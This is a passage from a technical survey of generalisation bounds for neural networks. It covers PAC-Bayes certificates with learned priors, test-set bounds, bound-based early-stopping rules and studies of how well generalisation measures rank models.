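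However, the threshold is specific to this bound, which is loose when errors are rare. In the binary-KL form, networks with no training mistakes need a probability of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ for the same 1.5% certificate, and networks with a 1% training error need about 10⁻²¹. With this form, the 20-cluster prior would certify an error of about 0.1%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would relax the requirement, but the difference is so large that their MNIST example is a weak argument against PAC-Bayes bounds in general.

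The dependence on the prior's spread remains, because the theorem also covers the binary-KL form. A probability of 10⁻³⁹⁰ corresponds to a divergence of about 900 nats. With Dziugaite and Roy's prior, centred on random starting weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats and the training error was still 2.8%. A prior chosen without the data seems to be too far from any accurate network that the usual methods can find.

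### A held-out set in disguise

Training the prior on part of the data solves this problem, but it changes what the certificate measures. In the six runs from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the posterior's divergence from the prior was between 0.01 and 1.4 nats, while the fixed term ln(2√n/δ) in the same bound was 8 to 10 nats. As in the rerun by Bazinet and colleagues, the posterior had learned almost nothing from the reserved data, which served mainly as a held-out set. The Chernoff bound also certifies error from held-out data, but its fixed term is only 3.4 nats.

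García-Pérez and colleagues also conclude that, on harder problems such as CIFAR-10, the method is equivalent to a train-test split but more complex.

The size of the split matters in the same way. The next table gives results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on two datasets, with the random network's error beside each certificate.

| Share of data for the prior | Spambase certificate | Spambase error | MNIST certificate | MNIST error |
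|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 40.6% | 32.1% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 75% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Spambase has only 4,601 examples, so using more than half of them to learn the prior leaves too few to compute a good certificate. The certificate gets worse even though the network hardly changes. MNIST has enough images for the certificate to keep improving past that point. Choosing the size of a test set involves the same trade-off.

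The posterior can learn more from the reserved data, but the certificate then rises quickly. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* trains a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with each of four objectives, always from the same prior. The centre of that prior has an error of 25.2%.

| Training objective | Divergence per example (nats) | Error of random network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound | 0.0035 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
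| Quadratic bound | 0.0089 | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Bound with an adjustable parameter | 0.061 | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| Bayesian objective with a weak divergence penalty | 1.51 | 22.0% | 86.3% |

The last network is about three points more accurate than the prior's centre, but its certificate is almost useless. The network with the best certificate is no more accurate than the prior's centre.

### Training on all the data

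Supporters of these certificates reply that a held-out set wastes data, since a PAC-Bayes posterior can learn from every example. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning. When they removed at least 75% of the data from four real datasets, their certificates were clearly lower than both the Chernoff and the binomial test-set bounds, which contradicts Foong and colleagues. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they used real data and trained the posterior directly on a bound, while Foong and colleagues used artificial problems and optimised the whole learning procedure.

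The size of the test set may explain more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues always held out 10%, which left about nine test examples in the 92-example version of Spambase. Even with no mistakes on nine examples, the binomial bound on the error is 31% at their confidence level, so no classifier tested this way could have matched the PAC-Bayes certificate of under 20%. With half of the 92 examples held out, four mistakes would give a bound of about 20%. Foong and colleagues got their best result by holding out 60%, so the 10% split was probably a weak baseline.

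On large datasets, holding out some data reduces accuracy only a little. The convolutional MNIST network with a certificate of 1.55% has a test error of 1.04%. The same paper reports a test error of 0.92% for an ordinary network of that design, trained on 57,600 of the 60,000 training images with the other 2,400 kept for tuning. If the developers had kept 2,400 untouched images and measured the same error on them, the Chernoff bound would be 1.52%. That is lower than the certificate, and the ordinary network is also more accurate and has no random weights.

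If self-certified learning uses all the data for training, there is no held-out error to compare with the certificate, so a mistake in the code or a broken assumption is harder to notice.

### A hundred labelled examples

The argument about waste is stronger when labels are scarce and a good starting model exists. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) certify models adapted to a new task with only 100 labelled examples. Model merging takes several networks with the same architecture, each trained for another task, and averages their weights with adjustable coefficients. Only the coefficients depend on the new data, so the bound has to account for only those few numbers, even if each network has billions of weights.

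The image experiments merged seven versions of CLIP, a vision-language model with about 88 million parameters, and tested the result on a dataset that none of the seven had been trained for. The prior was a normal distribution centred on equal coefficients. The table shows two of the merging methods, both trained to minimise the bound. The simpler one learns a single coefficient per network. The other learns one for each layer of each network and uses half of the 100 examples to build its prior.

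| Dataset | One coefficient per network: test error | Certificate | One per layer, learned prior: test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.9% | 34.5% | 11.7% | 30.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 34.1% | 61.3% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 34.0% | 54.1% | 30.9% | 59.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 56.8% | 63.8% | 56.7% | 75.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 64.5% | 77.6% | 54.9% | 86.1% |

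The certificates are far above the test errors on MNIST, but all of them are better than random guessing. Without the learned prior and the bound as the training objective, every certificate for the layer-by-layer method was 100%. A variant that restricts the coefficients to a fixed list of values has a slightly looser bound, but that bound covers a single merged model with no random weights.

Kim and colleagues also compared a learned prior with a plain split, which used half the examples for merging and half for a test-set bound. The PAC-Bayes certificate was usually lower, even though its fixed term is about twice that of the Chernoff bound with 50 examples left over. Its advantage must therefore come from better merging coefficients, which the posterior can refine with all the data.

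The certificates need a correction because Kim and colleagues originally estimated the random model's training error from ten sampled models. By their formula, a strict allowance for ten samples would add about 43 percentage points at 97.5% confidence, compared with about four for 1,000 samples. They repeated one method with 1,000 samples and report that its certificates stayed below 100% on all five datasets.

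They also merged versions of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, for 15 reasoning tasks. Here a test-set bound on the original model is a serious alternative, because that model is already fixed and all 100 examples can be used to test it.

| Task | Original model's mistakes on 100 examples | Its binomial bound | Merged model's test error | Merged model's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
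| Boolean expressions | 19 | 28.1% | 24.7% | 36.8% |
| Hyperbaton (word order) | 21 | 30.3% | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| Sports understanding | 27 | 36.8% | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Snarks (spotting sarcasm) | 66 | 75.2% | 39.2% | 60.3% |
| Causal judgement | 92 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 65.5% |

The binomial bounds use 97.5% confidence, the level implied by the paper's figures. For the first three tasks in the table, counting the original model's mistakes gives a lower guaranteed error than merging. For the other 12 tasks, including the last two in the table, the original model does so badly that merging gives the lower guarantee. But all five tasks in the table have two possible answers, so the last two certificates, 60.3% and 65.5%, are worse than the 50% error expected from guessing. No Mistral certificate for a two-answer task beats both guessing and the binomial bound on the original model.

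With more labels, the certificates become useful on their own. At a few thousand examples, the image certificates came within five points of the training error on all five datasets, but with that many labels the developers could also have set some aside as a held-out set.

### What a bound depends on

Some researchers want a bound to explain why a network works, in addition to putting an upper limit on its error. A held-out set measures the error but doesn't explain it. A compression certificate is usually higher than the measured error, but it depends on a stated property of the network, a description so short that a lucky fit to the sample is implausible.

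Certificates with learned priors lack this advantage. They are low because a network trained on the first part of the data did well on the second, and they don't explain why it did. Picard-Weibel and colleagues write that PAC-Bayes then "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". Picard-Weibel and colleagues are more favourable to the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, whose prior uses no data and favours networks with short descriptions. But they credit the insight to the idea behind that prior, that compressible networks generalise, and not to the PAC-Bayes theorem used to calculate the bound.

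## Choosing when to stop training

Developers may also want a bound to tell them when to stop training, and a loose one might still do that. Longer training keeps lowering the training loss, but the test loss often falls and then rises again as the network begins to fit peculiarities of its sample. Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from near the low point. Developers usually hold back a validation set, measure the loss on it during training and keep the checkpoint with the lowest value. This set must be separate from the test set, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. (Language models that see their training text about once rarely need early stopping.)

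Developers could compute a bound at every checkpoint and keep the checkpoint where it is lowest, without needing a validation set. For this purpose, how the bound changes during training matters much more than how large it is.

### When the lowest bound marks the best checkpoint

At any checkpoint t, the bound equals the test loss plus the slack. The best checkpoint, t*, also has the lowest bound if, for every other checkpoint t,

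slack at t* − slack at t < test loss at t − test loss at t*

The bound is lowest at t*, the checkpoint with the lowest test loss, as long as the slack there exceeds the slack at any other checkpoint by less than the difference in their test losses. Constant slack meets this condition, however large it is, and so does a bound that is always ten times the test loss. If the slack grows during training, the bound can reach its minimum before t* but not after it, because every later checkpoint has more slack and at least as much test loss. If the slack shrinks, the minimum can come after t*. In either case, the test loss at the checkpoint with the lowest bound exceeds the test loss at t* by at most the difference in slack between the two.

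Here is an invented case, in which an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Test error | Bound | Slack | Bound-to-test ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.315 | 10 |

All three bounds are valid and, for ten classes, far from vacuous. But the network with the lowest bound, at epoch 10, makes 71% more mistakes on the test set than the network at epoch 200. From epoch 10 to epoch 200, the test error falls by 2.5 percentage points while the slack grows by 22.5 points. Epoch 200 would have the lowest bound only if its slack were below 11.5 points.

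In a simple model, a loose bound can put the stopping point far too early. Suppose the training loss after t epochs is a/t and the true generalisation gap is ct. The test loss is their sum, which is lowest at t = √(a/c). If a bound overstates the gap by a factor of 100, its minimum is at √(a/(100c)), a tenth of the best stopping time. With a = 1 and c = 0.0001, the test loss is lowest at epoch 100, where it is 0.02. The bound is lowest at epoch 10, where the test loss is 0.101, about five times as high.

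The bound here overstates the gap by a constant factor of 100, which distorts the choice of when to stop, whereas a constant factor on the whole loss would be harmless. The bound-to-test ratio would not reveal the problem. At epoch 10 the bound is 0.2, twice the true loss, and in this model the ratio at the bound's minimum never exceeds 2, however large the overstatement.

### Stability bounds

Stability arguments produce a penalty much like ct. Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer applied them in 2016 to stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a training example (or a small batch), computes the gradient of its loss and moves the weights a short distance against it. The step size sets how far. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker restate the result for convex losses, which have no local minimum above the global one. The proof imagines two training runs on samples that differ in a single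 example:

1. Both runs start from the same weights and visit the examples in the same order.
2. A step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights further apart, provided the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough.
3. A step on the example that differs can separate them by at most 2L times the step size, where L is the greatest length a gradient can have.
4. The two networks' losses on any input then differ by at most L times the distance between their weights.

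Replacing one example can therefore change a loss by at most 2L² times the sum of the step sizes used on that example. Averaging over all n examples gives

expected generalisation gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes)

With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, each epoch adds 0.2 to this bound regardless of dataset size, because an epoch over more examples also takes more steps. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous after five epochs. Adding data tightens the bound only if the number of steps grows more slowly than the dataset.

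The second step of the proof fails for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, so shared examples can also drive the two runs apart. Chen and colleagues work out how fast this could happen under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After training time t, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most 2Lt/n for a convex loss and

(2L/(βn)) × (e^(βt) − 1)

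for a non-convex one, where β limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. With L and β equal to 1, 50,000 examples and a training time of 10, the limits are 0.0004 and 0.88. Hardt, Recht and Singer avoided the exponential by shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t, which gives a bound that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Chen and colleagues point out that training on such a schedule may not converge. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, the limit stops growing with time, so the penalty would not force an early stop.

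### Certified stability over training time

In October 2026 Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker replaced the algebra with a computation on the actual training run. Starting from the weight intervals described earlier, their method does the following:

1. It passes held-out examples through the network with every weight confined to its interval, which gives a lowest and a highest possible loss for each example.
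2. It averages the differences between highest and lowest loss and adds a statistical allowance for the limited number of held-out examples.
3. It repeats this for several numbers of replaced examples, k, including one run in which all n could be different.
4. It multiplies each result by e^(−βk), where β is now a chosen discount rate, and takes the largest.
5. It multiplies that by a correction factor, because the theorem covers the average gap over all possible training sets and the developers have only one.

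The default discount rate is 1/√n. With 500 examples, the discount halves the result for about every 15 additional examples replaced. With δ = 0.05, the correction factor is about 3.9 at every checkpoint. In the simple model above, multiplying the gap by 3.9 would by itself halve the stopping time.

The experiments measure the bounds over training steps on four tasks. The networks are small, with one hidden layer of 16 units, and on two of the tasks they are trained on features from a larger pretrained model.

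| Task | Input to the trained part | Training examples | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interleaved crescents of points | Coordinates | 1,600 | 10 to 2,500 |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 50 summary features of each image | 500 | 10 to 1,000 |
| ImageNet, animal or not | Features from a frozen ResNet-18 | 500 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Tweets, hate speech or not | Embeddings from Gemma-4-E2B | 500 | 5 to 400 |

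On the crescents, the certified bounds were consistently lower than the algebraic bounds and competitive with numerical estimates that give no guarantee. Unlike the certified bound, the algebraic bound applies only when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the smoothness constant.

The certified bounds loosen as training gets longer, because the interval for a weight at one step widens the interval for its gradient at the next. With a learning rate of 0.05 and gradients clipped at 0.1, a weight can move by at most 0.005 per step, so after 1,000 steps it could be anywhere within 5 of its starting value if every example were different. Smaller clipping limits gave tighter bounds on the hate-speech task, and larger batches also help. On ImageNet, the bounds loosened as the trained part grew from one hidden layer to five.

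If a bound's slack grows with the number of training steps, the bound reaches its minimum too early in training, and it is hard to tell when this has happened. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's warning about the verifier's overestimates applies here. A checkpoint after 50 steps may have a lower bound than one after 500 only because its intervals have widened less. They suggest using the bounds as a signal for model selection, but they did not test a stopping rule.

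The experiments compute the bound from 500 or 1,000 held-out examples, at least as many as they train on in three of the four tasks. A simpler alternative is to measure the error directly on those examples. With 1,000 held-out images, developers could certify the error at all six MNIST checkpoints at 95% confidence by adding 4.9 percentage points to each measurement. Because the allowance would be the same at every checkpoint, the one with the lowest measured error would also have the lowest certified error.

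### Tracking overfitting from the gradients

The gradient-flow bound of Chen and colleagues has a main term, Γ, that developers can compute from the training data alone:

Γ = 2 √(D × G / n)

D is the fall in training loss since the start. G is the squared length of each example's loss gradient, averaged over the examples and accumulated over training time. Both keep growing, but slowly once the gradients are small.

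In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. Γ rose and then levelled off, much as the measured gap did. It is far more informative than the norm-based bound of 12,557 mentioned earlier for the same network. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, both the gap and Γ rose with the share of random labels. Γ also tracked the gap for a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues propose that developers watch Γ to predict overfitting and find the best stopping time without test data.

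Because Γ never falls during gradient flow, the natural rule is to stop when the training loss plus Γ is smallest. Differentiating this sum shows that it rises once the average squared length of the individual gradients, divided by the squared length of their average, exceeds √(nr) − r, where r is G/D. For 4,000 examples and an r of 10, the threshold is 190. Early in training, most examples' gradients point in similar directions, so the ratio is small. Later the gradients conflict and mostly cancel, which is a plausible sign that the network has begun to fit individual examples.

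However, a correlation between Γ and the gap is not enough for the rule to work. If Γ were always three times the gap, the two curves would correlate perfectly, but the rule would still stop training about 1.7 times too early in the simple model above. Γ also leaves out two of the theorem's terms. Chen and colleagues say that their bound captures overfitting when training time is proportional to the number of examples, but over such long runs their analysis allows one of the omitted terms to stay the same size however much data there is. The theorem therefore gives little support for the rule in the phase where developers would most want to use it, and the evidence for using it then is the plotted curves.

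### Linear models

The clearest example of a loose bound with its minimum in the right place comes from linear regression. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, start from a uniform-convergence bound. (Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the sample.) For a linear model with weights a, trained from zero, the bound is

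population loss ≤ training loss + 2C‖a‖/√n + 3M √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, C is an upper bound on the norm of an input, and M is an upper bound on the loss. During training, the first term falls, the second grows as the norm of the weights increases, and the third stays constant.

In one test, Hoang and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of ten units on 10,000 images to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. They then froze the hidden layers, reset the output layer to zero and trained only its ten weights.

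| | Step | Test loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest test loss | 356 | 0.1166 | 0.2138 |
| Lowest bound | 357 | 0.1166 | 0.2138 |
| Training without end | | 0.1172 | 0.2274 |

The bound is 1.8 times the test loss, but their minima are only one step apart because most of the gap between them is constant. Of the 0.097 gap at the minimum, 0.081 comes from the bound's third term, which doesn't affect where the minimum falls. For 0s against 1s, the bound is 2.9 times the test loss, and the minima are at steps 415 and 418.

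Developers can find the stopping time without training the output layer. In a linear model under gradient flow, the training errors are sums of exponentials that decay at rates fixed by the inputs, so the whole curve can be calculated from the data. For the 3s and 5s, this calculation gave step 342, and a cruder formula based on a kind of signal-to-noise ratio gave step 400. The test losses at those steps were 0.1166 and 0.1167.

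These experiments make early stopping look easier than it usually is. Training indefinitely would have raised the test loss by only 0.0006, so almost any stopping time after the first few hundred steps would have worked. The bounds are probably not valid certificates, because Hoang and colleagues seem to have trained the hidden layers on the same 10,000 images, while the theorem assumes that the inputs to the linear model are fixed. The theorem also requires a limit on the weights' length that does not depend on the data, but a small union bound would remove that requirement.

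Comparing losses supports the conclusion about penalties drawn from the simple model. With squared loss, the bound's second term would be 2M times as large, or four times in these experiments, and the bound's minimum was further from the minimum of the test loss.

The rule fails when the model has more weights than training examples. The second term then grows faster than the training loss falls, so the bound rises from the start and the rule gives a stopping time of zero. This can also happen with fewer weights than examples. With 256 weights and 512 examples from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the rule's stopping time was zero. With 16,384 examples it was step 45, compared with step 46 based on the test loss.

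### Self-labelled data

A stopping rule matters more when a method changes its own training data. In self-training, a model learns from labelled examples, labels some unlabelled ones, adds them to the training set and learns again, so its mistakes can accumulate in the data. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) bounds the gap between population loss and the loss on the altered training set after any number of rounds.

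The bound has two parts. The first limits how unrepresentative the original labelled sample could be. The second limits how far the algorithm can have moved the sample since then. This second part assumes that a small change in one round's data causes only a limited change in the next round's, which developers can check for their own algorithm. The theorem assumes nothing about whether the model's own labels are correct. Only the first part involves chance, so the bound holds for all rounds simultaneously, and developers can stop training whenever they like without a union bound.

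The paper's worked example predicts pipeline failures from a pipe's age and pressure, using a logistic model that starts with 10,000 labelled pipes and adds one self-labelled pipe per round. At 95% confidence, the bound on the gap after T rounds is

0.163 + 1.549 × (1 − 0.9999^T)

To keep the gap below 0.2, the developers must stop before round 240.

This rule enforces a limit rather than minimising the loss, so the stopping point depends heavily on the limit chosen. A limit of 0.17 allows 43 rounds and a limit of 0.25 allows 575, while a limit of 0.15 rules out even the initial model. Minimising the bound would not help. Self-labelled examples can make the training loss look better, but the bound on the gap is always at least as large as that improvement, so the sum of the two is never lower than it was before self-training began. A bound that allows for arbitrarily bad labels can limit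 how much harm self-training does, but it cannot show that self-training helps.

### Validation sets with a valid bound

Ordinary early stopping can also come with a guarantee. In an exercise in his lecture notes, Seldin distinguishes three procedures for a network with a validation set of m examples:

- The developers always keep the network from a fixed epoch, such as epoch 100. The test-set bound applies unchanged, with ln(1/δ) under the root.
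- They train for T epochs and keep the network with the lowest validation loss. The union bound over T networks replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(T/δ).
- They set no limit, and stop when the validation loss has not improved for some time. The union bound must then cover infinitely many epochs, so epoch t gets the share δ/(t(t+1)). These shares add up to δ, and the term becomes ln(t(t+1)/δ).

In the third case the allowance grows with t, but so slowly that it seldom changes the decision. The table applies this allowance to the invented example from the start of this section, assuming that the validation errors equal the test errors. The last column divides δ differently, giving each epoch half the share of the one before.

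| Epoch | Validation error | Bound, 10,000 examples | Bound, 1,000 examples | Bound, 10,000 examples, halving shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 8.0% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 11.9% |

With 10,000 validation examples, the lowest bound is correctly at epoch 200. With 1,000, it is at epoch 50, where the error is half a point higher. If each share of δ is half the previous one, the penalty grows much faster and the lowest bound moves back to epoch 10. The looser training-set bounds fail in the same way, but here the failure comes entirely from how the developers divided δ.

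Seldin also compares setting no limit on the number of epochs with fixing a limit T in advance. If δ is at most 1/2 and t is at most T, then t(t+1)/δ is at most (T/δ)². Setting no limit therefore at most doubles the logarithm, which makes the bound at most √2 times as high. It can also make the bound much lower, for instance when the network was still improving at epoch T. With the shares 1/(t(t+1)), the bound becomes vacuous only after a number of epochs exponential in m, so in practice it never requires stopping. With halving shares and 1,000 validation examples, the bound becomes vacuous after about 2,900 epochs.

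### Stopping without validation data or a certificate

A validation set is less useful when many labels are wrong. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are random mistakes. A network with a true error of 6.0% would then have an expected validation error of 43.3%, and one with 3.5% would have 41.9%. The better network still has the lower error on average, but the difference shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.4, and with 1,000 validation examples each validation error has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

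*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduces Label Wave, a stopping rule that doesn't require identifying which labels are wrong. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch and averages the count over the last few epochs. It saves the weights each time this average reaches a new low and stops training when the average has not improved for a set number of checks.

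In experiments with a ResNet-18, Yuan and colleagues found that the count and the test error fell together while the network learned from the correctly labelled examples, then rose together as it began to fit the wrong labels. Fitting the wrong labels also affected the correctly labelled examples, and after the turning point the network could no longer predict more than half of them consistently over eight epochs. The count later fell again as the network memorised the training set, so the rule uses the first low point rather than the lowest.

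The count comes with no guarantee and does not estimate the loss, so developers cannot use it to judge whether the saved network is any good. It also depends on wrong labels disturbing the predictions. On clean data the predictions might settle down, leaving no turning point to find.

### When test loss falls late

All of these rules have trouble if the test loss rises and then falls again. This pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, mostly occurs in models with many more weights than training examples. The second fall can end below the first low point, long after the training loss has reached almost zero. In an invented example, the losses might be:

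| Epoch | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |

Between epochs 200 and 2,000 the training loss can fall by at most 0.001, so a bound made of training loss plus a penalty can fall with the test loss only if the penalty shrinks. A stability penalty based on the sum of the step sizes always grows, and so does Γ under gradient flow. Bounds with either penalty cannot have their minimum at epoch 2,000, however tight they were at epoch 50. A compression bound could, because its penalty depends on the final network, which might have a shorter description at epoch 2,000 than at epoch 200.

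Hoang and colleagues check for late improvement. Linear regression has an exact formula for the end point of training, so they can compare the bound at its first minimum with the bound after infinite training, and continue if the second is lower. However, late improvement typically occurs when weights far outnumber examples, where their rule already fails.

Developers can use a validation set to detect a late fall in test loss if they keep training. In the invented example, a rule that stops after 100 epochs without improvement would return the network from epoch 50, whereas continuing to epoch 2,000 would halve the test loss. Training for longer adds little to the statistical allowance. With 10,000 validation examples, Seldin's shares and a loss between 0 and 1, the allowance rises from 2.3 points at epoch 50 to 3.0 at epoch 2,000. The cost of computing is a much bigger obstacle, since the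 developers would have to pay for 40 times as much training without knowing whether the loss would fall again.

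## Choosing between models

Developers often have several finished networks and want to keep the best one. For this purpose a bound can be far above the test loss, provided that it puts the networks in the right order. In this invented example, one bound is ten times the test error and the other is never more than 20% above it:

| Network | Test error | Loose bound | Close bound |
|---|---|---|---|
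| A | 3.0% | 30% | 3.60% |
| B | 3.2% | 32% | 3.50% |
| C | 3.4% | 34% | 3.45% |

The loose bound ranks the networks correctly, while the close one ranks them in reverse order. As with early stopping, a bound puts two networks in the wrong order only if the better one has more slack, by more than the difference in their test errors. From A to C, the test error rises by 0.4 points, but the slack of the close bound falls by 0.55, so the bound falls. The slack of the loose bound rises from A to C, which widens the gaps between the networks' bounds without changing their order. Real certificates can also rank models wrongly. The safety judges with the tightest certificates made more mistakes on test data than ordinary LoRA judges, whose certificates were vacuous.

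### What a lower certificate proves

Suppose network X has a certificate of 20% and network Y has one of 30%. Both certificates are correct if X's true error is 18% and Y's is 5%. A certificate is only an upper bound on error, so a lower certificate doesn't prove that a network is better. To prove that X is better, the developers also need a lower bound on Y's error that is above 20%.

The binary-KL form also gives a lower bound on the true error with almost no extra computation, because the equation kl(q, p) = K has a second solution for p below the training error q. For the 2,000-bit network of the running example, which has a training error of 2.0%, the lower and upper bounds are about 0.3% and 6.6%. These bounds can prove the network better than a rival with an equally long description only if the rival's training error is above about 12.5%, where its lower bound passes 6.6%.

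Held-out data separate networks much more finely than certified bounds do, especially if the developers compare the networks example by example. Suppose two networks make 250 and 300 mistakes on the same 10,000 examples. Separate 97.5% limits put the first network's error below about 2.8% and the second's above about 2.7%, so they don't show which network is better. If the networks share 200 of those mistakes, the first alone is wrong on 50 examples and the second alone on 100. If the networks were equally good, those 150 examples would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

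### Rank correlation

In 2019 almost every bound for a realistic network was vacuous, so researchers asked whether the bounds at least ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They trained each network until its training cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted which networks did well. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They tested over 40 measures, which were either the main terms of published bounds or quantities that researchers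 had found to correlate with good test results.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This is the share of network pairs that the measure and the generalisation gap put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and a τ of 0.5 means three-quarters of the pairs are in the right order. In the invented table above, the loose bound has a τ of 1 and the close bound a τ of −1.

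A high τ can be misleading. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, so a measure that reflected depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362, even though it couldn't help anyone choose between two networks of the same depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a grouped score, Ψ. They took three networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, computed τ for those three, and averaged over all settings of the other six. Ψ is the mean of the seven results, one per hyperparameter. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

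| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with normal distributions | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
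| True gap plus random noise of two points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm is computed by squaring every weight in a copy of the network, feeding in an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. Its τ is barely higher than that of the depth-only measure, but its Ψ is nearly three times as high, so it carries information about more than depth. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights, in the worst direction, that raises the training error to 10%.

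The spectral-norm bound did so badly that choosing the network with the higher value would have been right for 77% of pairs. It failed for all seven hyperparameters. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually shrinks the gap, but it was also associated with larger norms.

Sharpness did best of the 40 measures, ordering about 74% of all pairs correctly. Its Ψ was higher than that of the true gap with noise of two percentage points added, which is about the noise from a validation set of 400 images if the networks have an error near 20%. Sharpness was therefore roughly as useful as a few hundred held-out images when one setting changed, and clearly worse across the whole collection. It is also not a bound, and when Jiang and colleagues put the relative sharpness back into a full PAC-Bayes bound, the ranking was no better than with the original bound.

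### From the average to the worst case

An average can hide complete failures. A measure that is perfect in 90 comparisons and always wrong in ten others has an average error rate of 10%, which looks reliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst case.

They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a network with three layers and the same design with four. They trained ten networks from different random seeds for each setting, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. The sign-error is the share of these 100 pairs in which a measure picks the wrong network, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They evaluated 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), in about 1.6 million comparisons, and left out pairs of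 settings whose difference in test error was within the noise.

Every one of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 100% for at least one pair of settings. The failures depended on what changed:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the data grew. Some products of Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly for small networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for other norm-based bounds.
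- **Depth.** Many measures failed for most pairs. One of the better ones, based on how much noise the weights tolerate, did well when depth went from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.
- **Width.** Every measure failed somewhere. Width hardly affected the test error of these large networks, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings differed by more than the noise.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

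After the 2020 study, path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures still did well on average, but developers could no longer assume that a good average would hold for their own comparison. The two studies are hard to compare directly because most of the 2019 networks used dropout, none of the 2020 ones did, and the 2019 study didn't filter out noise. The worst case over thousands of settings is also a very harsh standard, since a measure does badly if it fails in just one. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, reply that the right score depends on the use. Someone searching for an architecture needs a bound that responds correctly to architecture, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs one that responds correctly to sample size.

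Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1. The length of that vector reflects how widely the data separate, and a valid bound on the error grows with it. But doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound without changing any predictions. The length was informative only because of the rule that produced the weights, so it can be uninformative when comparing networks from different training recipes.

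### Measures that move when the test error does not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, investigated this concern by making changes to training that hardly affect the test error and recording how far each measure moved. The changes included switching between Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, altering the learning rate or stopping rule, and continuing after the network had fitted all its training data. The study also checked whether the measures responded when the task became harder.

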